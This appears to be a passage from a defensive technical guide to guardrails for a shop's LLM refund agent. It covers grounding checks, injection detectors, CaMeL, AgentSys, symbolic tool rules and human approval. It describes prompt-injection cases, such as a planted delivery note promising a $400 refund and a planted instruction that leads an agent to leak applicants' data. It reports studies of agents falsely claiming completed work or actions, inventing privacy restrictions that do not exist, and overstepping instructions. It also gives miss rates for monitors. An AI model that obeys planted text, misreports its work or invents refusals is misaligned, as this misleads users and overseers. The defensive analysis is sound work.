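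ShieldAgent, AgentDoG and Safiron were already weak here because they were designed for complete runs or plans, so TS-Guard and StepGuard give the fairer comparison. Both are step-level guards trained on structured calls, but only TS-Guard changed much. StepGuard's matched training examples may be part of the reason, but five specialized guards are too few to establish the cause.

Hiding the agent's stated reason for an action from the guard also changed some verdicts. Claude's false-positive rate on AgentDojo fell by 3.2 points, probably because the agent's reasoning often repeated the injected instruction. AgentDoG's rate rose by 11.9 points. Operators should therefore measure error rates again whenever they start or stop showing a guard the agent's reasoning.

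Demirkiran and Ernstberger could undo the formatting effect completely by converting each command back into a structured call before the guard received it. The conversion works for their rewritten actions because each corresponds to exactly one tool call, but it doesn't work for arbitrary programs that an agent writes. The refund agent already uses structured calls, so the shop can mostly ignore the problem. If the shop later adds a coding agent, it should test the guard on that agent's actual commands, including many harmless ones.

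## Checking answers against their sources

A reply can be polite, harmless and free of personal data but still wrong. If the refund agent promises a customer her money in 3 working days when refunds take 10, a safety classifier and a PII detector will both let the email through. A grounding check looks for such errors by comparing the agent's answer with the text it was supposed to draw on. Models make these errors even when given the right document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites October figures from the company Vectara on how often models hallucinate when they summarize supplied documents. The rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% for the latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google.

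### From claims to a verdict

A typical check works like this:

1. The guardrail engine splits the answer into claims, ideally with one fact in each.
2. It pairs each claim with the source text, or with the passages that seem most relevant.
3. An entailment model, which is a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another, scores how well the source supports the claim. An LLM judge can do this instead.
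4. The engine combines the scores into one.
5. It blocks or flags the answer if the combined score is below a threshold. High scores are good here, unlike the scores of an injection detector.

Suppose the agent writes: "We've approved your $40 refund. You can keep the broken kettle. The money will take 3 working days to arrive." The sources are the order record and the shop's refund policy, and the scores are hypothetical.

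| Claim | Closest source text | Relation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop approved a $40 refund | "Refund of $40 approved June 9" | Supported | 0.97 |
| The customer can keep the kettle | None | Unsupported | 0.35 |
| The money will take 3 working days | "Refunds take 10 working days" | Contradicted | 0.03 |

The mean is 0.45 and the minimum is 0.03. With a threshold of 0.4, an engine that uses the mean sends the email, while one that uses the minimum blocks it. Padding also raises the mean. If the agent added three correct claims that each scored 0.97, the mean would rise to 0.71, but the customer would still get the wrong date.

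The minimum has the opposite weakness, because one mistaken score can block a good answer. If the scorer wrongly marks down 5% of supported claims and its errors are independent, using the minimum will block 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of correct answers that contain ten claims. For a refund email with only a few claims, the minimum is probably the better choice.

Some scoring methods also penalize contradictions no more than other unsupported claims. The judge prompt in *WinSyn* (2026) gives a supported claim 1 point, a partly supported claim half a point and an unsupported claim none, then takes the mean. It has no separate category for contradictions, so a wrong date would lose no more points than a detail missing from the source.

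Grounding checks generally don't look for omissions. A judge prompt in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) fails answers that add to or contradict the source but passes incomplete ones. If the agent's email left out the policy's requirement that the customer return the kettle first, it would still pass.

### Three commercial checks

IBM's Granite Guardian checks the whole answer at once. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* describes the April 2026 version, which takes the documents, the answer and a definition of "ungrounded", and outputs "yes" or "no". "Yes" means the answer is ungrounded, which is easy to misread. In an optional thinking mode, the model writes its reasoning first, though IBM warns that it may not be faithful.

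Amazon Bedrock Guardrails gives each answer two scores, one for grounding and one for relevance to the user's question, and the operator sets a threshold for each. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes two tiers. The Classic tier lowers the grounding score for anything the source does not state, even a reasonable inference or a friendly phrase. The Standard tier allows for reasoning and conversation, so it would suit a customer email better. Classic is the default, and updating a Standard guardrail without naming the tier resets it to Classic.

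Azure AI Content Safety has a fast mode that returns only a verdict and a slower one that explains which parts are ungrounded. Operators also specify whether the text is medical or general, and whether the task is summarizing or answering questions. A preview feature in Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* rewrites ungrounded text to match the source, for example by changing a 5% interest rate to 4.5%.

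| | Granite Guardian 4.1 | Bedrock Guardrails | Azure AI Content Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source length | 8,192 tokens for all text, in IBM's sample code | 100,000 characters | 55,000 characters |
| Answer length | Shares the same 8,192 tokens | 5,000 characters | 7,500 characters, also for the question |
| Languages | English | English, French and Spanish in Classic, more in Standard | English |

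The Azure lengths come from the 2024 edition of Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, so Microsoft may have changed them since. Bedrock also limits the question to 1,000 characters, about 170 words. Many customer complaints would exceed that, so the shop would have to shorten them before the check.

An engine may also handle less text than its documented limit. J C (2025) reported in a customer post on a Microsoft forum, *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, that a preview version of Azure's check caught an ungrounded text at 750 characters but missed it at 751, with no error. This is one person's report from March 2025, and the fault may have been fixed since. Any operator can repeat the test in a few minutes by adding a false sentence to answers of different lengths.

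### Results on LLM-AggreFact

The standard public test is LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced. It combines existing datasets in which people labeled claims, most of them written by language models, as supported or unsupported by a document. It now has 11 datasets and 29,320 test claims. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing would score 50%.

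The table gives average scores from Hobbs and Hinson, IBM Research and *ThinknCheck* (2026).

| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Three models combined | 79.5% |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0% |
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | 78.1% |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | 77.4% |
| Granite Guardian 4.1, thinking | 8 billion | 76.4% |

On November 15, 2026, nimble-v4-max had the highest score on the public leaderboard. Hobbs and Hinson built and sell GauntletScore, which asks several models about each part of a claim and counts evidence against the claim only if two models agree. The 95% interval for GauntletScore's result runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so it is effectively tied with the leader. Scores across the whole table span only about three points, so the order is a weak basis for a buyer's choice.

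GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. At those rates, if the refund agent made 1,000 claims in a week and 50 were unsupported, the check would catch about 39 of the 50 but also flag about 172 of the 950 supported claims. Fewer than one in five flags would be correct. One of GauntletScore's component models accepted more of the supported claims (89.1%) but caught fewer of the unsupported ones (66.6%).

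*Grounding Probes* (2026) shows in a real test how F1 falls when errors are rare. Its detector, which uses the internal activity of a model that reads the answer, had an F1 of 76.3% overall. For two models that gave ungrounded answers only about 10% of the time, F1 was about 40%.

A checker's score also depends on the kind of text. MiniCheck scored 50.0% on a set of scientific claims, no better than guessing, while ThinknCheck scored 64.7%. The shop should therefore test a checker on its own emails and policies, as it would an injection detector.

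### Long sources, combined facts and numbers

Checking an answer is harder when the source is long. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 81.0% when the source had fewer than 200 words and 77.4% when it had 800 or more. The accuracy of one of its component models, used alone, fell from 80.2% to 74.7%.

The hardest cases include long summaries with one wrong detail. One part of LLM-AggreFact pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, and Granite Guardian 4.1 scored 60.6% on it in thinking mode. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, compared with 21 for the component model. GauntletScore was right and the component model wrong in 15 cases, eight of which depended on checking the summary one sentence at a time. This is good evidence for splitting answers into claims, although 57 summaries is a small sample. Splitting can also make a check too strict. GauntletScore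 accepted 71% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, while the component model accepted 88%. The gap was often due to GauntletScore rejecting a fair paraphrase or objecting to a trivial missing detail.

Some claims need more than one document to support them. "You're within the refund period" may depend on a delivery date in the order record and a 30-day limit in the policy. If the engine compares the claim with one passage at a time, neither passage supports it on its own. Bedrock avoids this by evaluating all the supplied sources together. Another approach is to train the checker on such cases. According to *InFi-Check* (2026), the checker FactCG was trained this way, using generated claims that require several steps of reasoning.

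Software that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source can produce many false alarms. GauntletScore has such a rule, which rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones. A human reviewer would have received nearly four false alarms for each real error. The rule may still have had little net effect on balanced accuracy, because supported claims were much more common in the test.

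A number can also appear in the source and still be wrong in the answer. In IBM's example, an answer gives December 24, 1922 as the date of a film's first showing, but the source gives that date as the birthday of the man who showed the film. Other claims about quantity contain no digits, such as "we've refunded most of your order". *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) uses a list of language patterns to find implied quantities and treats its counts as lower bounds because the list is incomplete. In *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), three models acted as meeting assistants, and unjustified statements about quantity or completeness made up 16.9% of their 1,049 grounding failures.

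### False and planted sources

The main limitation of a grounding check is that it can't detect a false source. It compares the answer only with the source, so an answer that faithfully repeats a false source gets a high score. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes grounding from truth.

Suppose a customer writes in a delivery note that the shop has agreed to refund $400 for a $40 kettle. The agent reads the note and promises $400. If the engine uses the database result containing the note as its source, the promise passes the grounding check. An injection detector might also miss the note, because it contains a false claim but no instruction.

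The check can even flag a correct answer as wrong. If the agent ignored the note and offered $40, the engine might find that the answer contradicts the note. An automatic correction feature like Azure's could then replace the correct amount with the planted one. Microsoft advises developers to keep their sources accurate and up to date, but the shop can't do this for text that its customers write.

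When a developer labels text as a grounding source, Bedrock by default skips its other checks on that text, including those for prompt attacks and sensitive information. A developer who labels the database result this way to catch hallucinations would exempt the delivery note from injection detection. Adding a second label, "guard_content", restores the other checks.

The shop could use only its own policy and the order fields that staff control as sources. The check would then flag the $400 promise as unsupported, but it would also wrongly flag anything the agent correctly repeated from the customer's ticket. The engine would therefore need to treat statements like "you told us the kettle arrived broken" separately.

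Tool results can be false too. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a shopping site and received a forged success message. The agent declared the task finished without checking the order's status. A grounding check that used the forged message as its source would have accepted the agent's claim, though the experiment did not include such a check.

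### Invented tool arguments

Agents can also make ungrounded tool calls. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) calls an argument ungrounded if the user never stated or implied it, even if it is a plausible guess. For example, a user asks for a flight to Sydney and the agent books one for a date it made up.

Ordinary software can catch some invented tool calls by comparing them with the tool's schema, which lists the arguments and types the tool accepts. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies these errors. A schema check catches a tool that doesn't exist, an undeclared or missing argument, and a value of the wrong type, such as "lots" for an amount of money, but it can't catch an invented order number in the correct format.

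Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes a user asking an agent in a factory analytics system about faults at the bonding station. The agent searched for "BOND-1", but the station's identifier was "S4", so the search returned nothing. The agent reported that the station had no faults, when it had the highest fault rate on the line that week. A grounding check would probably have passed this report, because an empty result seems to support it.

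Qwen3-32B invented 43% of the identifiers in 72 tool calls. When Chethan limited the arguments to identifiers from the factory's configuration, the rate fell to zero. This was almost guaranteed, since the agent could no longer submit an invented identifier, but it could still have picked the wrong real one. The refund shop could similarly let its agent look up only orders belonging to the customer whose ticket it is handling.

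Classifiers are a weaker defence. Granite Guardian 4.1 has a balanced accuracy of 79% on a test of faulty tool calls. IBM's example is a call that uses the argument "video_id" instead of "aweme_id", an error that a schema check would catch with less computation. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained an add-on that reads the agent's internal activity while it writes the call. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, the add-on caught 38.7% of ungrounded arguments at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 28.3% for a separate judge model of similar size.

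### Claims of actions never taken

An agent may also report work that it did not do. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied this in 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. In one example, an agent told a customer that it had submitted her return request, but the database contained no return. Such false claims of success made up 45% to 48% of failures on airline and retail tasks. Agents failed about 22% of the retail tasks, so roughly one retail run in ten ended with a false claim of success.

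LLM judges were poor at detecting these claims. Advani measured the judges by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad run above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5. None of the five judges exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification, because confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 0.83. When each method could flag 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the best judge found 13%.

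Half of the classifier's flags were still false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Querying the database to see whether the return exists would be more reliable.

Newer agents also overstate their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it, but agents still skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or didn't mention the gap (27.5%).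 Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that opened every file.

A grounding check needs the log of tool calls as a source to catch such claims, because the files alone can't show whether the agent opened them. The check must also compare the claim with what the action established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a brief test with a simulated client and then assured the user that a plugin would start normally, but the plugin still hung. Similarly, if the refund agent has emailed the finance desk, the log supports "we've asked for your refund" but not "we've paid your refund".

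### Empty results and *Guardrails as Scapegoats*

An empty tool result is ambiguous. If a customer database returns no orders, the customer may have none, or the lookup may have failed without an error. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested how agents explain such failures, particularly whether they blame safety rules that don't exist.

Singh built 12 simulated business tools, for tasks such as fetching order histories and medical records, and wrote 30 harmless requests for them. Singh replaced each tool's result with one of four silent failures: an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code, or a record with almost all its fields missing. All four came with the status code for success. Each of four models answered every request under every failure, for a total of 480 runs. After excluding 84 runs with errors, Singh used another model to sort the remaining 396 answers.

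| Agent's answer | Standing instructions without safety language | With safety language |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a technical failure | 43.2% | – |
| Treated the failure as a real result | 56.6% | – |
| Invented a safety or privacy restriction | 0.25% (1 of 396) | 3.95% (15 of 380) |

The added safety language told the agent to prioritize privacy and not to share restricted or unauthorized information. No rule restricted the requested records, but some agents then said they couldn't provide them for privacy reasons. Nine of the 15 cases involved medical records, and none involved financial or inventory tools. An operator who read such a refusal might think a guardrail had worked and never repair the broken tool.

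The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study is small. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, all much older than current frontier models, and each run had only one request and one tool call. The 56.6% figure is also less serious than it sounds, because many of the answers Singh calls "fabrication" reported that no data was available, which is a natural reading of an empty list.

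Singh suggests flagging an answer if the tool result is empty and the answer contains words such as "privacy" or "not authorized". On the 396 original runs, this rule raised no false alarms but missed the only invented restriction, because the agent had worded it differently. The shop could reduce the problem by having the database tool return different messages for "no matching order" and "lookup failed". A grounding check could then flag an email that told a customer she had no order when the lookup had failed.

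## Combining network policies, classifiers and access rules

No single control described so far can stop all of the refund agent's failures, so the shop needs several. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes security advice for recommending layers of defence without working out how much protection each layer adds. That depends mainly on how often one layer catches what another misses.

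### How errors combine

Suppose a guardrail engine runs two injection detectors, each of which misses 30% of attacks, and blocks a text if either one flags it. If their misses are independent, an attack gets past both only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second detector adds nothing and 30% still get through. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that covers the cases in between:

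joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. For the two detectors, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 0.09 + 0.21ρ. A correlation of 0.4 raises this rate to 17.4%, nearly double the 9% for independent detectors.

Using two detectors together can increase false alarms. If each flags 1% of harmless texts, the pair flags up to 2%. A shop that screens 10,000 harmless tool outputs would then have up to 200 false alarms to review, instead of about 100 with one detector.

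The engine could instead block a text only if both detectors flag it, which reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system, which checks the actions of the company's coding agent. The first stage is fast and wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reasons about each flagged action and can clear it, which lowers the false-positive rate to 0.4%. But it also clears some dangerous actions, which raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

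### Checks that miss different attacks

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks miss the same dangerous actions. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were LLM judges. The table gives results for 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
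|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The patterns and the judge together did about as well as they would if their errors were independent, but the two judges together missed nearly five times as many actions as independent errors would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. But buying the second judge from another company may not help much, since Yang found no clear advantage for such pairs.

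A network rule should have even less in common with a classifier than Yang's patterns do, because it doesn't read the text. Wording that makes a hostile request look like routine business may fool two classifiers, but it can't change which hosts the policy permits. This is an inference, since Yang didn't test network rules. The evidence for the patterns is also limited, because Yang could not formally establish independence and nobody adapted the attacks to the checks. On another team's collection of dangerous shell commands, the overlap between the patterns' misses and the judges' misses was about midway between what independence would produce and complete overlap.

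Combining checks with independent errors also helps little if one check misses nearly everything. The patterns missed 52.9% on a set of cloud-computing and infrastructure actions that they did not target. For the refund agent's emails, an egress policy that permits the mail service misses 100%, so the joint miss rate equals the classifier's.

Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the whole system. Extra patterns for cloud systems cut the pattern layer's miss rate by a fifth, but they caught nothing that any panel of three judges had missed. Yang therefore recommends choosing checks that work in different ways and measuring them together.

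### Deterministic limits or content inspection

Red Hat argues that machine-learning guardrails, though valuable, can't give regulated industries the guarantee they need. A bank may have to prove to an auditor that an agent could not have accessed a particular resource. A detector with a low miss rate shows only that the agent probably didn't access it. A deterministic control, which always returns the same decision for the same request, can support the claim that the agent couldn't have.

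A deterministic control also keeps working when a company changes models. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) reports that, given the same blatant injections, Claude refused all 26 and the current GPT-5.6 models refused all 30, but earlier GPT and Gemini set-ups complied in 18 of 36 and 27 of 36 cases. A company could therefore become more or less exposed without changing any of its own code.

The operator needs content inspection because actions it has to permit can still cause harm. Once the shop lets its agent email customers, the egress policy allows an email with dangerous advice about a kettle just as it allows any other email. Proof that the agent can reach only approved hosts doesn't protect a customer who follows that advice. The shop also has to check the content of the email, and no fixed rule will cover every case of free-text advice.

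Both arguments are sound, but Red Hat's is about which resources an agent can reach, while the other is about whether a particular use of those resources is acceptable. Red Hat's own plan includes both NeMo Guardrails and OpenShell, so the practical disagreement is about which control should take precedence. A deterministic limit is the better choice for a harm that the shop can define exactly, but it can still fail every time if it is misconfigured, as when an operator leaves a policy entry in audit mode.

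Content inspection can also be deterministic. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter on the model's output stopped every leak across 15,000 attacks. Combining defences that relied on the model itself made leaks less severe than any one of those defences alone, but did not stop them. The researchers had planted the secrets, so they knew in advance what a leak would contain. The shop also knows its customers' account numbers in advance, but not what dangerous advice would contain.

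### CaMeL: planning without untrusted text

Some defences limit what hostile text can do without trying to recognize it. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes roughly these steps:

1. A planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted text. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that sets out which tools to call and how data moves between them.
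2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the operator's policies.

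For the refund agent, the program might extract the order number and type of complaint from the ticket, look up the order, and email the finance desk if the item arrived broken. An injected demand for other customers' order histories would have no effect, because the program has no step that fetches them. The ticket could still influence which planned steps the agent takes, for instance by falsely reporting damage.

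Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *AGENTSYS* that no AgentDojo attack succeeded against CaMeL, but a GPT-4o-mini agent using it completed only 30.0% of tasks, compared with 63.5% without a defence. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found a similar loss of utility with a recent model. On newly generated cases, CaMeL let 2.5% of attacks succeed and utility was 27.5%, while the detector PromptArmor let 7.5% succeed and utility was 90%. All the reported percentages are multiples of 2.5, so the test may have had only 40 cases, and the difference between 2.5% and 7.5% could be two attacks.

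CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness much less when the plan doesn't depend on what the untrusted text contains. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested it on summarizing a web page, where it stopped all 210 attacks and the agent still produced nine good summaries out of ten. The request "Handle this ticket" is harder, because the plan depends on whether the customer wants a refund, a replacement or an apology, and the planning model has no access to the ticket's text. The shop would have to write these cases into the program in advance or send unusual tickets to staff.

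The protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave three agents CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicants' records, which included a planted instruction. A second passed the summary to the third as part of a request. The third agent's planning model treated the planted instruction as the user's, and the agent emailed the data to a stranger as well as the colleague.

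Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The fix reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly for the strongest models.

### Data-flow tracking

Even with a fixed plan, hostile text can change the values that the agent puts into a tool call, such as the amount of a refund. The labels in CaMeL's fourth step are meant to prevent this. If the agent computes a value *v* from two others, *a* and *b*, a cautious rule is:

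sources(*v*) = sources(*a*) ∪ sources(*b*)

readers(*v*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

A value computed from *a* and *b* has all the sources of both, and only people who may read both may read it. Suppose Maria and the finance desk may read Maria's record, while Ada and the finance desk may read Ada's. If the agent writes an email using both records, only the finance desk may receive it. The shop could also refuse any refund amount whose sources include customer-written text, which would block the delivery note's $400 refund for a $40 kettle.

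In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL let through 138 of 141 attacks in one category when its policy checks were off and the agent used MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it blocked every attack, but task completion fell sharply. In the same paper, a newer system, RANDORI, had near-perfect security and completed as many tasks as an undefended agent, so the drop in task completion may not be inherent to the approach.

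Some cases seem to defeat the approach itself. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill and an attacker controls the bill, the agent can follow the user's request exactly and still pay the attacker. Four independently designed systems had trouble with the same few cases, including this one. In two other trials, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. CaMeL's planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, and without policy checks the attacks succeeded.

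The refund agent has a mild version of this problem on every ticket. A refund has to depend on the customer's account of what happened, so a policy that excluded all customer-written text would prevent the agent from doing its main job.

### AgentSys: keeping raw text out of memory

In an ordinary agent, a hostile tool output stays in the context and can influence every later decision. Wen and colleagues designed AgentSys to keep such text away from the main agent:

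1. Before the main agent calls a tool, it lists the fields it wants back, such as an order number and a type of complaint.
2. A temporary worker agent reads the raw output in a separate context and fills in the fields.
3. The main agent receives only the worker's answer.
4. If the worker tries to do something with outside effects, such as sending an email, an LLM validator compares the action with the user's request. The validator doesn't see the raw output, so an injection there can't address it directly.
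5. If the validator refuses, another model removes apparent instructions from the output and the worker tries again.

The table gives Wen and colleagues' AgentDojo results with GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard is the injection detector that blocked many harmless outputs in Liu's tests. Progent applies fixed rules to tool names and arguments.

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens used |
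|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.7% | 0.82 million |
| PIGuard | 43.3% | 0.9% | – |
| Progent | 63.4% | 7.2% | 2.60 million |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0.0% | 6.09 million |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% | 3.25 million |

AgentSys was nearly as secure as CaMeL and didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, although it used about four times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Separate contexts provided most of the security. Without the validator and the cleaning step, 2.2% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 56.1% of tasks.

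AgentSys doesn't offer the firm guarantee that CaMeL aims for. The main agent checks only that the worker's answer is valid JSON, a standard data format, so a text field can still contain an instruction. When attackers adapted to the design, their success rate rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% on banking tasks. The validator also doesn't check tool calls that the main agent makes itself, so if a malicious instruction in the "complaint" field causes the main agent to send an email, AgentSys won't block it.

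### Symbolic rules on tool calls

The simplest of these defences is ordinary code that checks each tool call. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call such checks symbolic guardrails. For example, an airline's cancellation tool can block a request unless the ticket belongs to the customer making it. Other rules can require a login before any other tool call, require the user to confirm an action, or replace the model's message with a fixed template.

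Hong and colleagues examined the safety and security requirements in three benchmarks and judged that code could enforce 93 of 126 (74%), nearly all of them with simple checks. They then ran agents with the full policy in the prompt, first without enforcement and then with it.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks with a violation, no enforcement | Tasks completed, no enforcement | Tasks completed, with enforcement |
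|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline bookings | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Enforcement reduced violations to zero, which was certain in advance because the researchers counted only violations that their rules could block. Agents also completed at least as many tasks as without enforcement, which is more surprising. When a rule blocked a call, the agent received an explanation and could try something else. The gain on airline bookings could be due to chance, but the other two gains are statistically clear.

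The remaining 26% of requirements included rules about tone, invented information and the order of steps in a conversation, along with rules that need common sense. "Don't offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks" is hard to write as code, because someone has to decide what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest using LLM judges for requirements like these.

Rules work especially well for limiting access to data. *The Stochastic Deputy* also tested a plausible business request for data that the agent should not have been able to select. Some models declined, but all 26 attempts to select the data succeeded because the interface allowed it. No detector can tell from the wording alone whether such a request is legitimate, since a legitimate user might write the same thing. Limiting the refund agent's lookups to the current customer's orders removes the need to make that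 judgment.

### Human approval

A person can judge cases that no rule covers, but only if they pay attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. While each tester worked on a coding task, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%), and Anthropic's classifier blocked it 937 times (89%). The classifier missed only six of the commands that the testers blocked, so using both would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110. The testers also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of the commands early on and 5% after 50 or more requests.

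Anthropic makes the classifier, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. But real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, though they reject 39% of whole plans. A company will probably get better decisions from its staff if it asks them rarely and about things that matter. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

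OpenAI has also automated this step in its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a reviewer agent considers only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, and it doesn't widen the sandbox. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, this reviewer reduced the success rate of injections against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic reports no successes in 720 attempts against each of three Claude models with auto mode on. Those models also resisted almost every attack without it, so the evaluation provides little evidence about how much protection auto mode adds.

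### OpenShell's policy advisor

An agent that starts with no network access will sometimes need a host that its operator didn't foresee. OpenShell's policy advisor, which is off by default, handles such requests as follows, according to NVIDIA:

1. OpenShell refuses a connection and tells the agent which host, program, method and path it refused.
2. The agent proposes a new rule, ideally for a single method and a narrow path.
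3. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the proposal and can give a reason.
4. If the developer approves, OpenShell loads the rule without a restart and the agent tries again.

The developer should judge the proposed rule itself. The agent also supplies a rationale, but a misled agent could write a convincing one.

Red Hat describes an additional mode in which OpenShell approves low-risk proposals automatically. A prover, which is software that checks a policy using formal logic, first determines whether the new rule would:

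- reach the special internal addresses that can expose cloud credentials
- let a protocol that OpenShell can't inspect reach a host for which the agent has credentials
- let a program use credentials at a new destination
- add a new HTTP method on a host where the program already uses credentials

NVIDIA's guide states that the advisor doesn't grant access automatically, so operators should check how their version behaves. The four checks, as Red Hat describes them, focus on credentials and would not by themselves block a new host that needs none, which could be a stranger's server. OpenShell also requires that a proposal raise no "security notes". This requirement might block such a host, but operators shouldn't assume it will.

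NVIDIA describes the prover more broadly, saying it checks whether permissions stay within boundaries the operator has defined. It could rule out the stranger's server if the boundary were a complete list of acceptable hosts, but it still couldn't determine whether the agent had a good reason for its request. The refund agent uses the same few hosts every week, so the shop can leave the advisor off.

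### Controls for the refund agent

The shop can now match each failure to a control. Rules and restricted tools come first because they work even when the model has been manipulated. Classifiers cover the cases that the rules can't express.

| Failure | Control that can stop it | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Emailing other customers' order histories to a stranger | A database tool that returns only this customer's orders, and a mail tool that fills in the recipient | The shop's software links a ticket to the wrong customer |
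| Uploading data to an unknown server or setting up mail forwarding | An egress policy with method and path rules, set to enforce | Misuse of the permitted mail path |
| Requesting a refund that nobody is owed | Rules on the order's owner, amount, date and earlier refunds, then a check by the finance desk | A customer lies about the damage |
| Sending a customer's whole record to the courier | A form with a field for the order number only | Some deliveries need more detail, which staff must send |
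| Revealing the internal risk flag | A database tool that leaves the flag out | Staff mention it in a note that the agent reads |
| Giving dangerous advice about a kettle | A safety classifier that applies the shop's own policy to each email | The classifier misses some advice |
| Promising the wrong refund date or claiming that the shop has paid | Fixed sentences that software fills in from the policy and payment records | Errors in the records or in the rest of the email |
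| Sending personal data to an outside model provider | Placeholders, or a model on the shop's own machines | The detector misses names and revealing details |

An injection detector is still useful, but the shop no longer depends on it. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector in the earlier example missed two of 20 hostile tickets a week. Attackers can no longer use those two tickets to obtain another customer's records or send mail to a new address. They can still try to get an undeserved refund or an unsuitable reply, though the reply would normally go back to the person who wrote the ticket.

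Dangerous advice is the hardest failure to control because it depends on free text, and even the best classifiers miss some of it. The shop could reduce the risk by sending staff every ticket that mentions overheating, burns or electric shocks. A word search would reliably find tickets that use those words, and the extra work should be small if such complaints are rare.

The false damage claim needs no prompt injection. A customer can write an ordinary ticket saying that a working kettle is damaged, and the request will pass every rule about orders and amounts. The shop had this problem before it used an agent, and it can still respond by asking for a photograph, requiring the customer to return the kettle, or accepting some losses on cheap items.
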